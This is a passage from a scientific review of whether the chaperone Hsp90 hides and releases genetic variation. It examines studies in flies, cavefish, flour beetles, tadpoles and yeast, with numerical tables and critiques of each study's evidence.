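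Other ways of impairing Hsp90 had similar effects. In a genetically mixed population, geldanamycin made scutellar and thoracic bristle numbers more variable but did not affect traits that normally vary more. In another experiment, wing area varied more in females with one *Hsp83* mutation, but with a second mutation it varied about as much as in one of the two controls. Debat, Milton and colleagues (2006), in *HSP90 and the Quantitative Variation of Wing Shape in Drosophila melanogaster*, concluded that Hsp90 helps buffer wing shape but does not control it. A natural variant of the Hsp90 gene has much the same effects as the laboratory mutations. *A naturally occurring variant of Hsp90 that is associated with decanalization* links the variant to the release of cryptic variation in canalized bristle traits but not in other bristle and wing traits, and reports that the effect depends on rearing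 temperature.

Some of the extra variation in the nine crosses was not genetic. With reduced Hsp90, scutellar and thoracic bristle numbers differed more between the left and right sides of the same fly and between flies of the same genotype. Genetic variation increased by a larger proportion, so differences between the nine crosses accounted for 27 percent of the variance in thoracic bristle number, up from 5 percent with normal Hsp90. For scutellar bristles, the share rose from 8 to 19 percent.

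The objection to the plant comparisons matters little here. Each average came from 50 flies, so with reduced Hsp90, chance differences between flies would add only about 0.008 to the variance of the averages. The published figures imply that the genetic variance in thoracic bristle number rose from about 0.010 to 0.146.

From these figures, Milton and her co-workers calculated how strongly each trait should respond to selection. For thoracic bristles, the expected response was up to about 14 times greater with reduced Hsp90. But when they ran a selection test on scutellar bristles in a laboratory strain called Canton-S, the response was smaller with reduced Hsp90. They bred from parents with different bristle numbers and raised some of the offspring on geldanamycin. About 15 percent of the parents' difference reappeared in offspring raised without the drug, compared with 4 percent in offspring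 raised on it, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

About 4.6 percent of untreated Canton-S flies had extra scutellar bristles, and geldanamycin appeared to make the bristle number less variable. One of the nine wild backgrounds showed a similar pattern. In that cross, 10 percent of flies with normal Hsp90 had only three scutellar bristles, compared with 2 percent of flies with the mutation. Hsp90 acted as a potentiator for the variants behind these abnormalities.

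Milton and colleagues explain both kinds of result with two thresholds. A fly grows four scutellar bristles if the strength of certain developmental signals is between a lower and an upper threshold. They estimate that the thresholds are about 6 standard deviations apart and that the *Hsp83* mutation weakens the signals by more than 2.5 standard deviations. In the following invented example, the thresholds are at −3 and +3, signal strength has a standard deviation of 1 within each strain, and a shortage of Hsp90 lowers signal strength by 2.

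| Strain's average signal with normal Hsp90 | Abnormal flies, normal Hsp90 | Abnormal flies, reduced Hsp90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 16% |
| +1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| +2 | 16% | 0.3% |

The same loss of signal produces many abnormal flies in one strain but makes another strain more normal. The extra bristles in Canton-S fit this account directly. Explaining the missing bristles in the wild background requires a further assumption, that an excessive inhibitory signal had suppressed them and the mutation reduced that signal.

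As in the threshold model of Waddington's results, no allele's effect on the underlying signal has to change. Variation could therefore stay hidden because development turns a continuous signal into a whole number of bristles, and Hsp90 would matter because it sets the strength of the signal. So Milton and colleagues doubt that Hsp90 evolved to canalize development. They think it more likely that cells first used it for general protein folding and later for regulating signals, and that each trait acquired its own stability.

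### Daily activity rhythms

Behaviour can also become more variable when Hsp90 is scarce. In *Hsp90 buffers behavioral variability by regulating Pdf transcription in clock neurons*, Coculla, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) recorded the activity of individual male flies, first in alternating 12-hour periods of light and darkness, then in constant darkness. In constant darkness, normal flies keep a cycle of about 24 hours and their activity peaks at similar times. Most *Hsp83* mutants also kept a cycle of normal length, but their peaks were spread more widely across the day.

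Restoring Hsp90 only in the clock neurons, the brain cells that time daily activity, brought the activity peaks of one mutant strain back together. Disabling *Hsp83* only in these cells spread the peaks apart. In the dark, 39 of the 82 flies with disabled *Hsp83* had a detectable rhythm, compared with 72 of 73 controls.

Some clock neurons make PDF, a signalling molecule that helps the groups of clock neurons keep time with one another. A fluorescent marker showed that the *Pdf* gene was less active in *Hsp83* mutants. When *Hsp83* was disabled in the clock neurons, the cells also contained less PDF in the early night. Low PDF is therefore a plausible cause of the scattered activity. However, flies with no PDF behave differently from *Hsp83* mutants, so Hsp90 probably affects the clock in other ways too.

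The study does not establish whether the extra variability is genetic. Coculla and colleagues favour the release of cryptic genetic variation over an epigenetic change, which they would expect mothers to pass to their offspring. When females with two copies of a weak *Hsp83* mutation mated with normal males, their offspring's behaviour was no more variable than usual. This is evidence against an epigenetic cause, but low PDF could also make each fly's clock less reliable, so that flies with the same genes behave differently by chance, much as genetically matched flies differed in bristle number. Researchers could test for a genetic cause by breeding separately from flies that are active early and flies that are active late, or by comparing the mutation's effect in many inbred strains, but the study reports neither kind of test.

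One of its crosses does show Hsp90 buffering a known genetic difference. All 54 flies with a single defective copy of *Pdf* kept a rhythm in the dark, as did 85 of 86 flies with a single copy of the weak *Hsp83* mutation. Only 44 of 52 flies with both mutations did. The defective *Pdf* copy had no effect on whether a fly kept a rhythm until Hsp90 was also reduced. But the *Pdf* defect is a laboratory mutation, so the cross does not show that ordinary flies carry hidden variants of this kind.

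### Inherited chromatin states

Sollars, Lu and colleagues (2003), in *Evidence for an Epigenetic Mechanism by which Hsp90 Acts as a Capacitor*, found that selection worked well in a fly strain with almost no genetic variation. If the capacitor hypothesis is right, selection should achieve little in such a strain because there is little variation to release. The researchers proposed that flies can inherit changes in chromatin, the combination of DNA and proteins that makes up chromosomes. Which genes are active depends partly on how tightly chromatin is packed and which chemical groups are attached to its proteins.

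The flies carried a mutation in the gene *Krüppel* that makes the eyes small and rough, and they were prone to outgrowths from the lower part of the eye. When mothers carried one of five *Hsp83* mutations, between 6 and 15 percent of their offspring had outgrowths. Mutations in several genes that help keep chromatin in an active state had the same effect. The mother's genotype mattered far more than the father's, and in the chromosome screen that led to these genes, offspring could develop outgrowths without inheriting the defective chromosome.

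In the selection experiment, Sollars and his co-workers bred a genetically nearly uniform strain and fed it geldanamycin for one generation. They then bred from flies with outgrowths for 13 generations without the drug. The share of affected flies rose until about the sixth generation and stayed high. In a later test, about 65 percent of the offspring of selected females had outgrowths. The figure fell to about 25 percent when the food contained trichostatin A, a drug that increases a chemical mark typical of active chromatin, and to about 35 percent with another drug that acts similarly.

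The drug results show that the outgrowths depend on the state of the chromatin, but not that flies inherit that state, because chromatin drugs could also suppress a trait with an ordinary genetic cause. The case for epigenetic inheritance therefore depends on how genetically uniform the strain was. Sollars and colleagues cite an upper limit of one single-letter DNA difference per 21,000 letters, taken from another strain that breeders had made uniform in a similar way. The gene-rich part of the fly genome has about 120 million letters, so this limit would still allow some 5,700 differences. Most would have no effect on the eye, but in a strain already prone to outgrowths a few could be enough. Variation survived in the inbred line D907, so such a strain can't be assumed to be uniform.

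Sollars and colleagues also found that the outgrowths returned to their original frequency after two or three generations of selection against them. They took this as a sign of epigenetic inheritance, which is often unstable. The quick return suggests epigenetic inheritance but doesn't establish it, because genetic responses can also fade quickly, as the response to heat shock did in the lines of Marzec and colleagues.

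Sangster and colleagues replied that the eye and wing traits reported in 1998 had spread through selection on genetic variation, and pointed out that some were specific to particular genetic backgrounds. An inherited chromatin state does not by itself explain why strains differ in their typical deformities, or why the effects of Hsp90 in plants map to particular places in the genome. Cryptic genetic variation does not readily explain a strong response to selection in a truly uniform strain. Both mechanisms could operate, as Sollars and colleagues allowed.

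### Transposons and new mutations

In 2010 Valeria Specchia and colleagues proposed that a loss of Hsp90 creates some of the variation it appears to release. Cells in the fly's germline make short RNA molecules, called piRNAs, that keep transposons inactive. Specchia's group found that impairing Hsp90 disrupts this system, which lets transposons become active and insert themselves into genes. They also found visible abnormalities in some descendants of *Hsp83* mutants and attributed these abnormalities to new mutations caused by transposon insertions. Two members of the group, Laura Fanti and Lucia Piacentini, later made a similar argument about heat shock and Waddington's results.

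This mechanism can explain why an abnormality persists after Hsp90 returns to normal, because the transposon stays in the gene. It could also supply new variation to a uniform strain. But it could explain the outgrowths that Sollars and colleagues selected only if many flies acquired suitable mutations, or one mutation spread, and the trait could then disappear within two or three generations of reverse selection.

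New transposon insertions are a poor explanation for other results. Larvae that eat geldanamycin become abnormal adults themselves, whereas a new germline mutation would first affect the next generation. Transposons also insert at many different places, so they should not produce the same typical deformity each time researchers impair Hsp90 in a particular strain. In the crosses by Milton and colleagues, the effect of the *Hsp83* mutation on bristles differed consistently between genetic backgrounds, which fits existing variants. Siegal and Masel also argue that a mild shortage of Hsp90 may not be enough to mobilize transposons.

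Researchers could distinguish the three explanations by sequencing the founders of a selected line and their descendants. Old variants should be present in the founders and more common in the descendants. New insertions should appear only in the descendants, and an inherited chromatin state should leave the DNA sequence unchanged.

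## Whether released variation helps organisms adapt

Deformed eyes and missing crossveins are unlikely to help a fly. The most common objection to the capacitor hypothesis is that almost all the variation Hsp90 hides is harmful in every environment, so releasing it only adds to the damage from stress. Rutherford, Hirate and Swalla, who defend the hypothesis, describe this objection as the belief that the variation is "unconditionally deleterious".

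The objection is that the released traits are useless and that the alleles behind them have harmful side effects elsewhere in the body. The second claim is more damaging to the hypothesis, because even a useful trait would be unlikely to spread if its alleles always did serious harm.

### The cost of released variation

In *Modularity and Intrinsic Evolvability of Hsp90-Buffered Change*, Carey, Gorman and Rutherford (2006) looked for such side effects in the deformed-eye lines of 1998. After 42 generations of selection, they inbred the three high lines further and compared them with the three low lines. The penetrance of the deformity differed by up to 120-fold between lines, but none of eight fitness tests separated the high lines from the low ones. The table gives the average of the three lines in each group for most measures.

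| Measure | Low lines | High lines |
|---|---|---|
| Flies with deformed eyes | 0.7% | 40% |
| Eggs that hatched | 87% | 91% |
| Eggs that became adults | 69% | 68% |
| Share of survivors when raised with wild-type flies | 41% | 42% |
| Offspring per female, lifetime | 818 | 679 |
| Offspring per female, per day | 19.5 | 21.6 |
| Female lifespan, first test | 46.1 days | 43.5 days |
| Female lifespan, second test | 25.5 days | 20.2 days |

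Females from the high lines had 17 percent fewer offspring over their lives and, in the second lifespan test, died 21 percent sooner. Each group had only three lines, and lines within a group differed widely, so chance could easily produce gaps this large. For the same reason, the experiment could have missed a real disadvantage that would matter a great deal in the wild.

Two features of the design also made any harm from the deformity harder to detect. The tests measured whole lines, and on average 60 percent of flies in the high lines had normal eyes, so if deformed flies did 20 percent worse, a line's average would fall by only 8 percent. All six lines also carried a mutation called *white*, which impairs vision. If the deformity harms eyesight, it may have affected these flies less than it would affect flies that see well.

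Carey and her co-workers also bred 1,432 families that combined chromosomes from the high lines with pieces from an unrelated inbred strain. If the alleles for deformed eyes were harmful, families with more deformity should have been less fit. Families from one high line showed no such relationship, and in families from the other two, more deformity went with slightly higher fitness. The researchers think this is possible because many alleles can produce the deformity, so selection can discard those with the worst side effects and keep others that affect the eye in the same way. They could not imagine an environment in which the deformity itself would be useful.

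The result may not apply to other traits, since the alleles responsible for missing crossveins in Marzec and colleagues' lines did seem to reduce fitness.

Wild flies with naturally low Hsp90 provide a broader test. Chen and Wagner (2012), in *Hsp90 is important for fecundity, longevity, and buffering of cryptic deleterious variation*, examined about 4,500 flies from 42 populations worldwide. In two Japanese populations and one from the Ivory Coast, some flies had a transposon just in front of *Hsp83*. In flies with two copies of this variant, the gene's activity at 25°C was 56 to 68 percent of normal. The variant was rare, making up 1.5 to 7.7 percent of the copies of the gene in the three populations.

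Flies with two copies of the variant did poorly. In lines from one of the Japanese populations, females had about a third as many offspring as normal females and lived 48.5 days instead of 56.9. Males lived 43.2 days instead of 54.6. In mixed cultures, the variant's frequency fell from 50 percent to between 7.5 and 30 percent within five generations. But flies also need Hsp90 to make eggs and sperm, so these results do not show that released variation is harmful.

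Chen and Wagner tested that more directly by inbreeding. Many harmful alleles are recessive, which means that they have an effect only in individuals with two copies, and inbreeding produces more such individuals. The researchers set up 42 small populations, half of them with the low-Hsp90 variant, and bred each from four males and four females per generation. After four generations at 25°C, the number of offspring per female had fallen by 23 to 47 percent in the low-Hsp90 flies and had not clearly fallen in the others. (They compared each type with its own first generation, not one decline with the other, and the decline in normal flies from one population was close to significant.)

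The contrast was much sharper at 28°C, which is only slightly warm for a fly. The low-Hsp90 populations died out after the first generation, while the normal ones lasted all three generations. When Chen and Wagner crossed separate inbred low-Hsp90 lines from the Ivory Coast, fertility rose from zero to about 12 offspring per female. The sterility was therefore partly due to recessive alleles, not to heat and low Hsp90 alone. Siegal and Masel add that new transposon insertions are an unlikely cause, because the researchers had mixed the two genetic backgrounds by repeated crossing before inbreeding the flies.

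Most of the variation that Hsp90 hides in these flies is therefore probably harmful, at least in the laboratory. However, the experiment measured the combined effect of many alleles, and a few of them could be useful in some environments. The capacitor hypothesis requires only a few useful alleles, so the most relevant evidence comes from particular traits in environments where they might help.

### Reduced eyes in cavefish and flour beetles

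Small eyes are a handicap in a river but could be an advantage in a dark cave, because eyes use a lot of energy and may compete with other sense organs during development. The Mexican fish *Astyanax mexicanus* has a river form with eyes and cave forms that have lost them through changes in at least 14 regions of the genome. Rohner, Jarosz and colleagues (2013), in *Cryptic Variation in Morphological Evolution*, investigated whether river fish already carry hidden alleles for small eyes.

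Exposing young river fish to radicicol, a drug that blocks Hsp90, raised the standard deviation of their adult eye size by 83 percent. Some treated fish had larger or smaller eyes than any untreated fish. An inbred strain of zebrafish showed no change in eye size under similar treatment, which suggests that the drug does not simply damage developing eyes.

Cavefish have no visible eyes, so the researchers measured their eye sockets. The drug made the sockets smaller on average but did not make their size more variable. Rohner and colleagues infer that selection in the cave had removed hidden alleles for large eyes and kept those for small ones. A cave population founded by a few fish could also have lost some of the variation by chance.

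To test whether the change was heritable, the researchers mated treated river fish whose eyes were smaller than those of any untreated fish. The offspring grew up without the drug and still had small eyes, often smaller than any in the untreated group. At least part of the released variation was therefore genetic. The paper describes no comparison line bred from the smallest-eyed untreated fish, so it is unclear how much the drug improved the response to selection.

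The study also tested a natural stress, the low salt content of cave water. The water's electrical conductivity can be as low as 230 microsiemens, compared with about 1,300 in nearby rivers. When river fish developed in similar water, they switched on the same stress genes as fish given radicicol, and the standard deviation of their eye size rose by 50 percent. This is good evidence that entering a new habitat can release variation. But the researchers did not measure how much Hsp90 was free, and low salt could also affect the eyes in ways that don't involve Hsp90.

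The main gap was that Rohner and colleagues did not identify the genes behind the variation in eye size. Without knowing those genes, nobody can check whether cavefish carry the same alleles that radicicol exposes in river fish. The same laboratory was still searching for them in 2022. *Tenth International Symposium on the Hsp90 chaperone machine* reports that Hannah Grunwald presented a plan that year to combine existing genetic maps with drugs that block Hsp90's helper proteins.

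The study did not measure fitness either. *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* describes a long dispute over how much of the eye loss is due to selection and how much to mutations that no longer mattered in the dark. The age of the cave populations also matters, because a young population has had less time to acquire new mutations. *Evidence for late Pleistocene origin of Astyanax mexicanus cavefish* argues for a recent origin and treats the hidden variation in river fish as compatible with that origin.

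Sayed, Şahin and colleagues (2025), in *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal*, supplied both missing pieces of evidence for another animal, the red flour beetle. Their stock came from wild beetles caught in Croatia in 2010. In the first experiment, they injected male pupae with RNA that temporarily silences *Hsp83*, then mated the adult males with untreated females. Many of the offspring had malformed legs, which later generations did not inherit. But when the researchers paired these offspring with one another, 32 of 757 beetles in the next generation had unusually small eyes, a trait nobody had seen in the stock before.

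They then fed larvae a drug that blocks Hsp90, called 17-DMAG, and found the same trait in the descendants.

| Treatment | Generation after treatment | Beetles with reduced eyes |
|---|---|---|
| *Hsp83* silenced in males | Second | 32 of 757 (4.2%) |
| Drug, low dose | First | 1 of 226 (0.4%) |
| Drug, high dose | First | 39 of 764 (5.1%) |
| Drug, high dose, first repeat | Second | 12 of 1,905 (0.6%) |
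| Drug, high dose, second repeat | Second | 7 of 712 (1.0%) |

The affected adults had eyes with 44 percent of the normal area and about a quarter of the usual number of facets. Sayed and colleagues bred one line of small-eyed beetles from the RNA experiment and another from the drug experiment. When they crossed the two lines, all the offspring had small eyes, which suggests that the same recessive allele caused the trait in both.

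To find the gene, they kept mixed lines of small-eyed and normal beetles for about 50 generations. Over that time, chromosomes exchange so many segments that the two types should differ consistently only near the gene responsible. They sequenced pooled DNA from 50 beetles of each type in each of two lines, and both comparisons identified the same short region. Twelve genes lay in or near this region. The researchers silenced six of them in other beetles, and silencing *atonal*, a gene that insects need to form light-sensing cells, produced the same small eyes in 41 to 74 percent of adults.

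*Atonal* was less active than normal in the small-eyed lines, but no difference in the protein it encodes could explain the trait. The variant is therefore probably in nearby DNA that controls the gene, though Sayed and colleagues have not identified it. They also found a possible link to Hsp90. Halving *Hsp83* activity in normal larvae reduced *atonal* activity by about 70 percent.

To compare fitness between siblings, the researchers mated beetles that carried one copy of the allele with small-eyed beetles, so each family contained both small-eyed and normal-eyed offspring. They then paired small-eyed siblings with each other and normal-eyed siblings with each other. The pairs spent three days in either constant light or a normal cycle of 12 hours of light and 12 of darkness, with too little flour to hide in. The table shows the average number of offspring that reached adulthood.

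| Light | Small-eyed pairs | Normal-eyed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 24.3 | 18.3 |
| 12 hours a day | 21.0 | 20.4 |

Small-eyed pairs had about a third more offspring in constant light, but the difference was not significant under the normal cycle. Flour beetles avoid light, so smaller eyes may spare them some stress. Small eyes are the clearest example in the animal studies of a trait that appeared after a loss of Hsp90 and improved reproduction in some environment.

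The measurement covers only three days of egg-laying, so it doesn't show whether the trait would spread if both types competed in constant light for many generations. The small-eyed siblings also had two copies of the DNA around *atonal*, while their normal-eyed siblings had one, so a neighbouring gene could have contributed to the difference. The test does not require constant light to reduce Hsp90, because Sayed and colleagues suggest that one stress may expose a variant that is then useful in a different environment.

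### Whether Hsp90 hid the beetle allele

The allele may have been hidden because it was rare and recessive. If a recessive allele makes up 1 percent of the copies of a gene in a large population, only about one individual in 10,000 has two copies of it. But when two carriers (individuals with one copy) mate, about a quarter of their offspring have two. Breeding beetles in single pairs could therefore expose such an allele without any change in Hsp90.

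The RNA experiment fits this explanation well. All 32 small-eyed beetles came from 2 of the 15 pairs. In those two families, 25.5 and 29.4 percent of the offspring had small eyes, close to the quarter expected when both parents carry one copy of the allele. *Hsp83* activity was already back to normal in the treated males' offspring. It was also normal in the small-eyed lines, yet 99.6 percent of beetles in the line from the drug experiment had small eyes. If working Hsp90 hid the effect of two copies of the allele, most of these beetles should have had normal eyes.

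Matings between carriers would be too rare to explain the result if the beetles were unrelated. For both beetles to be carriers in 2 of 15 random pairs, more than a third of the stock would have to be carriers, and about 1 beetle in 17 would have had small eyes all along. But a single carrier passes the allele to half its offspring, so a quarter of the matings among those siblings are between two carriers. If several of the 15 pairs were siblings from one such family, two affected families would be unsurprising.

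The first drug experiment is harder to explain in this way, because the small-eyed beetles were the immediate offspring of larvae that the researchers had picked at random from the stock. Families in that experiment averaged about 49 offspring, so 39 small-eyed beetles is roughly what three pairs of carriers would produce, out of about 15 pairs in all. Even if 5 percent of the stock's copies of the gene were the small-eyed type, both parents would be carriers in only about 1 random pair in 110, and the chance of three such pairs among 15 would be less than 1 in 1,000. So either the loss of Hsp90 contributed or the treated larvae were more closely related than a random sample should be. The trait also appeared in four separate experiments, which favours a role for Hsp90, though less strongly if the allele was fairly common.

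The study's control beetles were either injected with RNA that matches a bacterial gene or fed food without the drug. These controls test for effects of injection and handling, but they are less suited to testing for carriers, because a family can reveal a recessive allele only if a founding parent carries it. If 1 percent of gene copies are the small-eyed type, about 4 percent of founding pairs include a carrier, and 20 control pairs have a 45 percent chance of including none. A control group without small-eyed beetles would therefore be weak evidence that Hsp90 had hidden the allele.

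A better control would be to mate siblings from many untreated families. Researchers could also use the DNA differences near *atonal* to look for untreated beetles with two copies of the allele. If Hsp90 normally hides the allele's effect, these beetles should have normal eyes.

Sayed and colleagues argue that the allele was already in the stock, since new transposon insertions would be unlikely to hit the same gene in repeated experiments. They also think chromatin affects whether the trait appears. When small-eyed beetles ate trichostatin A, the drug that suppressed eye outgrowths in Sollars and colleagues' flies, 24 percent of their offspring had normal eyes. Light also had an effect. Matings that should have produced 25 percent small-eyed offspring produced 19.4 percent under the normal light cycle and 25.4 percent in constant light.

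A loss of Hsp90 in one generation might therefore change the chromatin near *atonal*, and later generations might inherit the change after Hsp90 had recovered. That would explain why the beetles had small eyes despite normal Hsp90, but the experiments do not show that it happened. The beetle study is strong evidence that an allele with no visible effect in a population can be useful in a new environment, and weaker evidence that Hsp90 kept it hidden.

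### Release under natural conditions

Variation is more likely to help if it appears when the environment has changed. Animals run short of free Hsp90 under stress, and they might also actively lower their supply in response to signs of danger. In *Downregulation of the evolutionary capacitor Hsp90 is mediated by social cues*, Peuß, Eggert and colleagues (2015) tested this by keeping healthy flour beetles with beetles they had pricked with a needle.

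After 12 and 18 hours, *Hsp83* was less active in healthy beetles kept with wounded companions than in those kept with unwounded ones. A second experiment found the same drop in males and females, whether or not they had mated. The reduction was 50 percent or less, similar to the effect of losing one copy of the gene in flies. Wounded beetles kept with healthy ones showed no such drop, so the response depended on the beetles' companions and not on injury. The healthy beetles kept with wounded ones also had higher activity of an immune enzyme, as if they were preparing for infection.

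Peuß and colleagues suggest that parents in a risky environment could benefit from having more varied offspring, since some might do well. Their experiment did not test this. They measured gene activity, not the amount of protein, and a cell may still have plenty of Hsp90 18 hours after it starts to make less. The beetles were also adults with fully formed bodies, so any new variation would have to appear in their offspring, which the researchers did not examine. *Hsp68*, a gene for another heat shock protein, also became less active, so the beetles may have been reducing their stress proteins in general.

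In nature, several conditions can also change at once, and the combination can determine whether variation appears. Terry, Nesta and colleagues (2026), in *Competition's Role in Shaping Cryptic Genetic Variation*, studied tadpoles of the eastern spadefoot, a North American toad. These tadpoles normally eat detritus. In a related group, *Spea*, some tadpoles develop into carnivores with large jaw muscles and short guts if they eat shrimp. Eastern spadefoots have no carnivorous form, so they may resemble the ancestors in which that form evolved.

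The researchers collected eggs from eight clutches and raised the tadpoles with their siblings, three or eight to a box. The tadpoles could eat as much as they wanted of either fish pellets, which stood in for detritus, or brine shrimp. The researchers then estimated heritability, the share of a trait's variation that is genetic. Full siblings share half their genes on average, so the estimate is twice the variance between families divided by the total variance.

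| Trait | Low competition, detritus | Low competition, shrimp | High competition, detritus | High competition, shrimp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body size | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Gut length | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Jaw muscle area | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Tail depth | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The shrimp diet raised the heritability of body size, gut and jaw traits in crowded boxes but lowered it in uncrowded ones, so a new diet alone did not release the hidden variation in these traits. Tail depth showed the reverse pattern. *Spea* carnivores are most common in crowded ponds with plenty of shrimp, so the hidden variation in the other three traits appeared in the conditions where it might have helped the carnivores evolve.

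These estimates are uncertain because they come from only eight families. Terry and colleagues give extremely small p-values for every difference, but they calculated them by comparing thousands of values simulated from the same data. Running more simulations can make such p-values smaller without adding any information about tadpoles. Heritability can also rise because non-genetic variation falls, and siblings may resemble one another because of the eggs their mother laid. The study shows how the environment may affect the release of variation. It did not measure survival, reproduction or Hsp90, so it does not show that the variation was useful or that a capacitor controlled it.

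### Hidden variation without a capacitor

Experiments with single molecules can test the benefit of hidden variation more directly, because researchers can let it build up first and then change the task. Eric Hayden, Evandro Ferrada and Andreas Wagner did this in 2011 with a ribozyme, an RNA molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction. They let mutations accumulate while selecting for molecules that still carried out the original reaction, then moved the populations to a new chemical environment. *Using genomics to characterize evolutionary potential for conservation of wild populations* (Harrisson, Pavlova and colleagues, 2014) reports that populations with a lot of hidden variation adapted six times faster than those with little.

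Jia Zheng, Joshua Payne and Wagner used a similar design in 2019 with a yellow fluorescent protein in bacteria. They let the gene collect mutations while selecting for proteins that still glowed yellow, and then selected for green. Populations with hidden variation evolved better green proteins than populations without it, and reached them through a wider range of sequences. Some of the earlier mutations had no effect on the yellow glow, or slightly weakened it, but allowed later mutations to improve the green. Because of this interaction between mutations, called epistasis, hidden variation can help even when none of it produces the new trait immediately.

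The researchers did not have to impair a capacitor such as a chaperone, or any other buffer, to release the hidden variation in either experiment. The variation was hidden because many sequences can perform the same task, and selection did not act on differences that did not affect performance. Changing the task made some of those differences matter. The same could happen in a wild population that enters a new habitat, even if its Hsp90 keeps working normally.

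To show that a capacitor helps populations adapt, an experiment would have to compare populations with and without the buffer, let both accumulate mutations, and then measure how quickly they adapt when the buffer fails. It would also have to check that the adaptation used the stored variation. Siegal and Masel note that some of the chromosome changes in yeast that has lost much of its Hsp90 appear beneficial under stress, so yeast could adapt faster after losing Hsp90 even if it had stored no hidden variation.

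Gene duplication allows such a comparison because a working second copy of a gene can hide the effects of mutations in the first. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) describes an experiment in which bacteria carried either one or two copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein while researchers selected for a change of colour. Populations with two copies accumulated more mutations and tolerated more genetic diversity, but they did not consistently evolve the new colour faster. Mutations often disabled one copy before it could acquire a new function.

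## New mutations compared with variation that has survived selection

The flies, plants, fish and beetles in the Hsp90 experiments carried mostly standing variation, from which selection had already removed many of the mutations that Hsp90 does not hide. The organisms often became more varied when researchers impaired the protein, but this does not show that Hsp90 normally protects organisms against mutation in general, as many biologists concluded.

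### How selection can make Hsp90 look like a buffer

Suppose 1,000 new mutations arise in a population. Of these, 600 have a visible effect only while Hsp90 works, 100 only when it is impaired, and 300 never. Hsp90 therefore potentiates six times as many mutations as it buffers. Selection then removes 95 percent of the mutations that are visible under normal conditions.

| Type of mutation | When they arise | After selection |
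|---|---|---|
| Visible only with working Hsp90 | 600 | 30 |
| Visible only with impaired Hsp90 | 100 | 100 |
| Never visible | 300 | 300 |

If researchers impair Hsp90 before selection has acted, the number of visible mutations falls from 600 to 100. If they impair it after selection, the number rises from 30 to 100, which makes Hsp90 look like a buffer even though it affects each mutation in the same way in both cases.

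The reversal requires strong selection. If selection removed only 80 percent of the visible mutations, 120 would remain, and impairing Hsp90 would still reduce the number visible. The example also assumes that Hsp90 rarely fails in nature. If frequent Hsp90 shortages let selection remove 90 percent of the buffered mutations too, only 10 of them would remain, compared with 30 potentiated ones.

The same illusion can arise when two alleles of a gene protect equally well against new mutations. Richardson, Uppendahl and colleagues (2013) describe a hypothetical case in *Histone Variant HTZ1 Shows Extensive Epistasis with, but Does Not Increase Robustness*. If a population has long carried only one of the alleles, selection has removed the mutations that are harmful with that allele, but not those that are harmful only with the other. Swapping the alleles therefore reveals hidden variation. Joachim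 Hermisson and Günter Wagner worked out the theory behind this argument in 2004.

Many genes should then reveal hidden variation when researchers disturb them. Richardson and colleagues cite a screen that found at least ten regions of the fly genome where the loss of one copy reveals hidden variation in wing shape. To show that a gene protects against mutation, researchers have to compare how well organisms withstand new mutations when the gene is intact and when it is impaired.

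### Yeast lines with new mutations

Kerry Geiler-Samerotte, Mark Siegal and their co-workers made this comparison for Hsp90 in *Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90* (2016). They used 94 mutation accumulation lines of budding yeast, all descended from one strain with two copies of each chromosome. A single colony, picked at random whatever its size, founded each new round of growth, so new mutations persisted almost regardless of their effects. After 100 rounds and about 2,060 generations, each line had gathered about four single-letter changes per set of chromosomes, as well as a larger number of changes in repetitive DNA. The share of single-letter changes that altered a protein was about what chance would produce, which suggests that selection had little effect on which mutations persisted.

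The researchers used versions of the lines with only one copy of each chromosome, so that recessive mutations could take effect. They grew the cells with and without a dose of geldanamycin low enough to leave growth almost unchanged. They typically photographed 500 to 1,000 cells of each strain in each condition, and software measured 132 features, such as the angle of the bud and the distance from the nucleus to the cell wall. Many of these features vary together, so the researchers condensed them into 29 composite traits.

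Their statistical model separated differences between lines from differences between cells of the same line, and allowed the drug to change both. This avoids a problem with simple comparisons of plant lines, where greater random variation can look like genetic divergence.

The lines responded differently to the drug in 27 of the 29 traits, so many of the new mutations interact with Hsp90. Inhibiting Hsp90 clearly reduced the variation between lines in seven traits and clearly increased it in none. The median change across all 29 traits was also a reduction. Hsp90 therefore tended to increase the effects of these mutations. This was also true among 20 lines that each had a single mutation in a protein-coding sequence, so combinations of mutations within a line do not explain it.

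Geiler-Samerotte and her colleagues also checked whether the drug had acted through Hsp90. Radicicol, an Hsp90 inhibitor with an unrelated chemical structure, changed the lines in almost the same way, with a median correlation of 0.95. Cutting the growth period from six hours to four gave a weaker correlation of 0.76.

They then repeated the experiment with yeast whose genes had been through natural selection.

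| Strains | Number | Usual effect of inhibiting Hsp90 on variation between strains |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation accumulation lines | 94 | Decrease |
| Strains used to brew ale | 36 | Increase |
| Strains from diverse habitats worldwide | 24 | Increase |
| A wild relative, *Saccharomyces paradoxus*, from English soil | 18 | Increase |
| Versions of those soil strains with one set of chromosomes | 18 | Increase |
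| Offspring of a cross between two of the worldwide strains | 78 | Decrease |

All four natural collections showed the opposite trend to the mutation accumulation lines. The trend appeared in two species and in very different habitats, although the four tests are not all independent, because one collection consists of descendants of another. Separate evidence also suggests that selection had constrained cell shape, since the natural strains differ far more in their DNA than the mutation accumulation lines do, but their shapes vary only slightly more.

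The ancestor of the mutation accumulation lines may have responded unusually to the drug. The 78 recombinant lines help to address this concern because they came from different parents. Each of their alleles had survived selection in one parent's lineage, but the combinations were new.

New combinations of alleles can produce trait values more extreme than either parent's. Suppose one parent has an allele that adds 2 units to a trait and another that subtracts 2, while the other parent has neither. Both parents have a value of 0. Offspring that inherit both alleles or neither also have a value of 0, but those that inherit only one have a value of 2 or −2. If both alleles need Hsp90 to have an effect, inhibiting it returns all the offspring to 0. Schell and colleagues interpret the recombinant result this way. They argue that potentiated variants are common in nature, but selection removes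 the combinations that produce extreme forms.

Some selection must have acted on the mutation accumulation lines, since a mutation that killed the cells would have ended the line. But most such mutations are harmful when Hsp90 is working, so losing them should, if anything, make Hsp90 look more like a buffer. The larger limitation is that the evidence covers only the shape of yeast cells, with one ancestor and one cross. New mutations that affect a fly's bristles or a plant's leaves could behave differently.

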